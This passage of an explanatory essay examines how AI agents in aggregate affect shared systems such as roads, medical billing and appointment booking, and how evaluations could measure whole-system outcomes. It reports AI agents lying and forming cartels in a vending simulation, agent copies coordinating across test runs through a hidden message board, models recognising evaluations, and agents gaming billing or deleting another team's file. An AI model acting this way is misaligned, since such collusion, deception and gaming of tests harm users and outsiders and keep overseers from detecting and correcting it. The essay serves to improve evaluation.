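| Rules that change incentives | Authority, and a harm that someone can measure and charge for | People who avoid the rule gain, so it needs enforcement |

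Developers can fix the shared mistake on the two identical roads themselves by having agents pick a road at random, and a charge would be a clumsy substitute. When each decision slightly harms many strangers, as on Braess's network, a charge is the most dependable remedy because it does not require users to accept a worse deal than their neighbours. The contest over medical bills also needs a change in the rules, which supports, at least for that problem, the claim that healthcare AI must change incentives. But a charge would not preserve doctors' skill at spotting polyps.

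Trivedi and colleagues put much of their hope in institutions, such as reputation systems and rules for how agents bargain. They add that affected people must be able to challenge decisions made for them, even correct ones. New Yorkers argued about their congestion charge for decades before it began, and they can vote against it, but a driver may never find out that an app has sent them on a longer route.

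Alignment still matters when there are rules, because a capable agent could help its user get around them. A charge for entering the zone gives a routing agent a reason to choose the better route, but a dishonest agent might hide the trip to avoid paying. A billing agent might learn which clinical signs trigger a higher payment and order extra tests to find them.

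## How evaluations could measure effects on the whole system

Alignment evaluations in 2026 look for misconduct such as an agent ordering needless tests to raise a hospital's bill. A navigation app that slows a city's traffic by giving every driver honest advice would pass these evaluations. Detecting the slowdown requires a different kind of experiment, one that measures the outcome for the whole system.

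### What alignment evaluations measure in 2026

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated audit of a model's behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes thousands of simulated scenarios, and the company has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of an earlier version, describes an investigator model that works through about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, playing the user and faking the results of the tested model's tool calls. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic reports separately on matters such as cooperation with misuse, unjustified refusals and misleading the user.

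Outside testers also score one model at a time. The security startup Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that reports how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read the full record of each run and label any rule-breaking.

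Such tests can detect harm to outsiders if it happens within a single run. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. But the score doesn't depend on how many people use the agent or how anyone responds to it, so it can't reflect a crowded road, a price that stays high because two programs monitor each other, or a doctor who gets worse at working alone.

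An average also doesn't show whether copies of a model fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one task a day and cheat 0.8% of the time. If they fail independently, about eight cheat each day. If the same trigger makes them all cheat, all 1,000 cheat on one day in 125 and none cheat on the other days. The average is the same in both cases. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate failures that happen together.

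Anderson found that the reports developers publish with new models include few tests with more than one agent. One exception is a set of basic multi-agent tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 5. The other is Vending Bench Arena, in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Claude models there lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left them out for Opus 4.8. Tests with rival agents can evidently find faults that a developer can fix. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) goes further in one respect, by monitoring agents in real online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

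Even a test of single agents assumes that one run does not affect another, and in 2026 that assumption failed. Anderson reports that during cybersecurity tests by the UK institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face set up a hidden message board out of file names, and one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. (OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models with weaker refusals, so the case is poor evidence about normal use.)

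### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The agents' message board is a strange case of interference, which may also have distorted the colonoscopy trials. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines the quantities that interference causes to differ. T(p) is the average result for people who have a new product when a share p of everyone has it, and C(p) is the average for people who don't.

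- The user-level comparison is T(p) − C(p).
- The spillover on people without the product is C(p) − C(0).
- The total effect of giving it to everyone is T(1) − C(0).

An ordinary randomised test measures the user-level comparison, but a company or city deciding whether to adopt the product needs to know the total effect. The two are equal if nobody's result depends on how many others have the product.

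In the 4,000-driver example, when a share p of drivers has the app, their trips take T(p) = 40 + 40p minutes and everyone else's take C(p) = 65 + 20p minutes. If a test gave the app to a random half of drivers, their trips would take 60 minutes and the others' 75, so the test would measure a saving of 15 minutes. Yet going from no users to all users lengthens every trip by 15 minutes, from 65 to 80.

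| Share with the app | App users | Other drivers | Saving the test reports | Users' real gain over 65 minutes | Delay to other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 66 | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 78 | 84 | 6 | −13 | 19 |

The reported saving is the sum of the last two columns. At half adoption, two-thirds of it is harm to the comparison group. At 95%, the app's own users are worse off than they were before the app existed, yet the test result still favors it. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

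Interference can also hide a benefit. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to relieve crowded networks. Spang and colleagues tested the cap on part of the traffic in one congested network, and the capped videos received data 5% more slowly than the others, as if the cap had made congestion worse. They then found two nearly identical links between Netflix and an internet provider. For five days they capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. On each link, capped sessions were again about 5% slower than uncapped ones. But capped sessions on the mostly capped link were 12% faster than uncapped sessions on the other. The cap had relieved congestion on the whole link, so even the few uncapped sessions there were 16% faster.

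The ordinary user-level tests were roughly right about one result, a 33% fall in the videos' data rate. The cap caused most of that fall directly, regardless of what happened in other sessions. User-level tests are therefore still useful for measuring effects that don't depend on a shared resource.

A laboratory experiment in the same paper resembles the contest over medical bills. Ten applications shared a link, and some opened two connections instead of one. In every mix, the applications with two connections each received twice as much data per second as those with one. When all ten opened two, none received data faster than when all ten used one, and the share of data that the computers had to resend tripled.

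### Turning a whole city on and off

A switchback experiment alternates between two versions over time instead of comparing users with non-users. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) explain in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* that this works because everyone gets the same version at any one time, so the two versions never compete for the same road or server. In the 4,000-driver example, a city that turned the app on one day and off the next would correctly measure 80 minutes with the app and 65 without it. Google's ten-city experiment used this design.

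The drawback is a small sample. Trips on the same day share the same weather and traffic jams, so analysts cautiously count each day in each city as roughly one data point. Six months in ten cities then gives about 1,800 data points, even if people make millions of trips. Arora and Kreidieh got more out of their data with a statistical model in which each city's estimate also draws on data from other cities and other hours of the day.

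Shorter periods would give more data points but increase carryover, the effect of one period on the next. Suppose half of the drivers remember the shortcut and keep using it on days when the app is off. Those days then average 67.5 minutes instead of 65, and the measured loss shrinks from 15 minutes to 12.5. For computer networks, Spang and colleagues suggest starting cautiously with one-day periods. They also advise treating 90–99% of traffic in each "on" period rather than all of it, because the small untreated remainder reveals the spillover.

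Slow responses are a much worse problem for switchbacks, which compare days with and without AI. A family that moves farther out because commuting has become easier adds traffic on both kinds of day, so the comparison misses the extra miles. It misses lost skill for the same reason. The Polish colonoscopy centres had in effect run a switchback, which showed a gain from AI even though detection on both kinds of day was lower than before AI was introduced.

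### Comparing whole cities or clinics

An evaluation can detect slow responses from the rest of the system if some places get the AI for a long time and others never get it, as in the trial at US veterans' hospitals. The evaluator has to choose places large enough to contain most of the response. That might be a city for a navigation app, or a local market with all its sellers for pricing software.

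This uses up sites quickly, because patients at one clinic resemble each other. With m patients per clinic and a correlation r between patients at the same clinic, the effective sample is smaller than the real one by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

If 20 clinics contribute 500 patients each and r is 0.05, the factor is about 26, and the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 385 independent ones. Adding more patients at the same clinics provides little more information.

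Comparing a group that uses AI with one that doesn't also misses effects that reach both groups, as when an insurer responds to AI scribes by cutting its rates everywhere. New York's congestion charge sped up traffic well outside the charging zone, so the nearest streets would have made a poor comparison group.

### Varying the share and releasing in stages

An evaluator can test whether some people's use of the product affects other people's results by giving it to different shares of people in different places. Without this interference, the gap between users and non-users is the same at every share, and non-users' results don't change as the share grows. A change in either suggests interference.

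Evaluators can also use tests at different levels of adoption to predict the effect of full adoption. In the 4,000-driver example, app users need 42 minutes when 5% of drivers have the app and 50 when 25% do, while the other drivers need 66 and 70. Extending straight lines through these points gives 80 minutes when everyone has the app and 65 when nobody does. The evaluator can therefore predict that full adoption would make the trip 15 minutes longer, without having given the app to more than a quarter of drivers.

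Straight-line extrapolation works here only because traffic on the hypothetical roads slows steadily as they fill. On a road that flows freely until it is almost full, small trials would show no slowdown until the jam began. This is a reason to also simulate high adoption rates, as Cornacchia and colleagues did for Italian cities.

Companies already vary the share of users who have new software whenever they release it in stages. Spang and colleagues recommend recording the results of users and non-users at every stage, which takes almost no extra effort. However, other things also change between stages. When Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to imitate a staged release, the results for connection speed were biased, probably because viewers behave differently at weekends. When they imitated a switchback with the same data, the results closely matched those from the paired links.

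Giving the product to a comparison group last would help separate its effects from those of weekends and holidays, which affect both groups. It would also reveal slow changes if the group waits for months. Few developers will want to hold back a popular product for that long, and the people waiting would miss any benefit it has.

Staged release has another bias, which can lead a team to reject a good product at the first bad result. Spang and colleagues tested pacing, which sends data in an even stream instead of bursts. In every partial trial, pacing looked 50% slower than the old method, but when all traffic used it, it was just as fast and far less data had to be resent.

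### Tests with populations of agents

These designs all need real users, so a developer can't use them before release. A developer can, however, put many copies of an agent into a simulated market or road network and let the copies respond to one another.

The simulations can be large. In *AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a small language model chose routes and departure times for 11,793 travellers over 100 simulated days. In one version, another model adjusted road charges on three of those days, and all 1.18 million decisions were valid under the simulation's rules. This shows that the software works, but not that real commuters would make the same choices, and each version ran only once. Simpler simulated drivers need much less computation. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) reports simulating a full day of 19 million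 trips in the San Francisco Bay Area in three minutes, with half of the vehicles able to reroute.

Where people and agents will share a resource, testing people and agents separately is not enough. Ezaki and colleagues used the behaviour of all-human and all-agent groups to predict how unevenly commuters in mixed groups would split between two roads. They measured imbalance as the average distance of a road's share from one half. For groups with 5, 10 and 15 agents among 20 commuters, the predicted imbalance was 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35. The actual imbalance was lower, at 0.07, 0.09 and 0.26, because people learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

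The designs differ most in which responses they can detect:

| Design | Extra use | Lost skills and new habits | Rivals' new strategies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchback on alternating days | Only changes within a day | No | Only from rivals that react within a day | Few data points |
| Whole cities or clinics | Yes, in a long trial | Yes, in a long trial | Only from rivals that respond site by site | Many sites |
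| Different shares in different places | Yes, in a long trial | Yes, in a long trial | Partly, and it shows how they grow with adoption | Even more sites |
| Staged release with a comparison group | Yes, over months | Yes, over months | Only if they spare the comparison group | Delay for those who wait |
| Population of AI agents | Only if the simulation includes it | Not in people | Yes, from AI rivals | Doubtful realism |

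No design does well in every column. An evaluator who expects doctors to lose skill needs a long trial in real clinics, but one who expects pricing programs to stop competing can start right away with a simulation.

### What researchers propose

Several groups now want developers to test agents together. Shen and colleagues concluded from studying teams of agents that a multi-agent system needs its own safety evaluation, whatever tests its members have passed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) calls for the same after showing that conformity can lead agents that behave well individually to drift into a stable bad state.

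Großmann cautions that such studies use different notions of alignment and that none shows its agents started out perfectly aligned. These caveats matter for the philosophical claim that perfect alignment would not be enough, but much less for testing, because developers can only release the imperfect models that exist.

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing populations, treating messages as interventions, and reporting who is made worse off. Their two-road experiment shows why messages matter. When they added the previous day's travel times to a tip about which road was emptier, the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes. When they added the same figures to a version of the tip that already included a warning, it fell from 95 to 86. The model had not changed, and the extra information was accurate both times. An evaluation that uses one set of messages is therefore weak evidence of how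 a product will perform with different ones.

An evaluation can show who ends up worse off by reporting results for each group as well as the average. When 15 agents shared the two roads with five people, the average alone would not have shown how much longer the agents' trips took.

In the workshop poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues compare shared code, databases and computing power to common pastures that users can exhaust. They propose measuring cooperation at several levels, including groups and whole populations, but leave open which levels and measures are practical. For the two-road game, one could record whether an individual agent ever switches roads, how alike a group's choices are, and how long everyone's trip takes. Trip times are the system outcome, and the other two measures help explain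 them.

A realistic test also needs agents with separate interests. Lee and colleagues do not consider a planner, a programmer and a reviewer to be a society when they work on the same software, since none of them has a goal of its own. By that standard, the teams Shen and colleagues studied can't stand in for rivals. Lee and colleagues want researchers to build test platforms with adjustable settings, such as how often the platform audits its agents, and to vary those settings systematically. They acknowledge that adding lifelike features to a simulation makes it harder to tell which feature caused a result.

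For software that makes predictions about people, Liu and colleagues propose judging the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome. They would compare it with what the organisation would otherwise do, which is often a manual priority rule and not random choice. One of their examples is a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, where a six-year randomised trial found a seven-point rise in the graduation rate. That is a result about students, and an accuracy score could not have supplied it. (Accuracy can even rise as patients do worse, as the radiotherapy example showed.)

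### Objections to testing the whole system

A system has no natural boundary, so an evaluator has to choose where to stop measuring. A faster route affects other drivers, then residents along the way, then house prices. Any policy trial has this problem, and it doesn't justify measuring only the effects on the user. The evaluator can list the affected groups before the test, and add more if the effects on those affected least directly turn out to be large. More measurement won't settle disagreements about values, such as whether an extra trip to see a friend counts as a gain or as traffic.

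Developers can also object that they don't control the system. Anthropic cannot know how many commuters will use Claude to choose a road, or what a rival's agents will do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly bases its case about misalignment on what the company's own models can do and tend to do, and on its safeguards.

The objection is largely right about forecasts, but developers can still test how similarly copies of a model choose, how they treat opponents and how they react to common messages. The business that deploys the agent can then supply the local facts, such as how many chargers a charging network has. Johnson points out that one of the most important of these facts, the ratio of capacity to agents, is a single number that one can know in advance.

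Developers' own reports suggest that simulations may mislead. Anthropic called a test of Mythos 5.1's ability to run influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because it used simulated people as targets. Models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that this recognition had influenced a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

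Agents are more likely to hide some failures than others during a test. Agents that know a cartel is forbidden might compete during the test and collude afterwards. Agents that all avoid an empty road are making a mistake that hurts their own users, so they have no reason to hide it. Simulations are therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. A traffic jam among simulated agents is a reason to investigate further, but a field trial is still needed even if the simulation runs smoothly.

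The remaining objection is that nobody can test every possible interaction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the number of interactions grows very quickly. Four models can fill four places in a market in 35 different combinations, and ten models can fill 20 places in about ten million.

A single well-chosen test is affordable, though. The main two-road experiment took 118,000 decisions, each with an answer of at most 400 tokens (word fragments). At the price of $40 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those answers would cost at most $1,900. Allowing 4,000 tokens for reasoning raises the limit to $19,000. Field trials cost far more, so evaluators need a way to decide which products deserve them. Three questions would screen out most:

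- Do the agents draw on a capacity that other people also need?
- Do they face opponents who can change their strategy?
- Do they replace a skill that people keep up by practising?

For a program that proofreads a diary, the answer to all three questions is no, so evaluating its individual decisions is enough. For a tool that writes complaints to a public office, the answer to the first question is yes, because the staff who read the complaints have limited time.

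### A plan for testing a booking agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that books specialist appointments for patients. The agent watches for cancellations day and night and takes the first suitable slot. Appointments are scarce, clinics can change their booking rules in response, and receptionists may lose practice at judging which patients can't wait.

Some arithmetic shows what to measure. Say that 1,000 patients want one of the 100 appointments that others cancel each week, and that an agent makes its user five times as likely as a non-user to get one. If a share p of patients has the agent, a user's chance is 50%/(1 + 4p) and a non-user's is 10%/(1 + 4p). In a pilot with 5% of patients, that is about 42% against 8%. When everyone has the agent, everyone's chance is 10%, the same as when nobody did. Any benefit to patients as a whole must therefore come from something else, such as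 filling appointments that would have stayed empty. The plan could run as follows:

1. Before testing, the company lists its outcomes: waiting times for users, non-users and urgent patients, empty appointments, and total visits. It also sets a limit, and will stop if urgent patients without the agent wait more than two days longer.
2. It tests a single agent for conduct, such as whether it exaggerates symptoms or holds two appointments at once.
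3. It simulates 1,000 patients with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of them using the agent. It repeats this with rival companies' models, with clinic software that can overbook, and with a message that many other patients are looking.
4. It runs a year-long trial in 24 areas with separate clinics. Eight areas get no agents, eight offer them to a random quarter of patients, and eight offer them to everyone.
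5. One day a month, receptionists in all 24 areas book without software, so that the company can compare their skill.

For simplicity, assume that every patient who gets the offer accepts it. The trial might produce these average waits:

| Areas | Users | Non-users | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | – | 20 days | 20 days |
| A quarter of patients | 14 days | 22 days | 20 days |
| All patients | 21 days | – | 21 days |

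Within the middle group, users wait eight days less than non-users, but two of those eight days come from non-users waiting longer than before. Full adoption makes everyone wait a day longer than before.

That extra day is uncertain. If areas typically differ by one day after adjusting for their waits in the previous year, the difference between two groups of eight areas has a standard error of half a day, so a one-day increase is only just distinguishable from chance. The eight-day gap would be much more precise because it compares thousands of individual patients, but it doesn't measure the effect on the whole system.

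The other records help explain the extra day. More total visits would suggest induced demand, and some of those visits may be worth the wait. More late cancellations would suggest that agents are holding appointments their users don't need. If so, the company could limit each agent to one booking and rerun the simulation before going back to the clinics. Worse results on the receptionists' days would suggest lost skill, which regular practice might restore.

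The trial would still not detect a response that affects all 24 areas. If a national chain of clinics noticed the agents and started requiring deposits everywhere, patients in the comparison areas would pay them too. The company should therefore record every clinic's booking rules throughout the year, including in areas where it has no customers.
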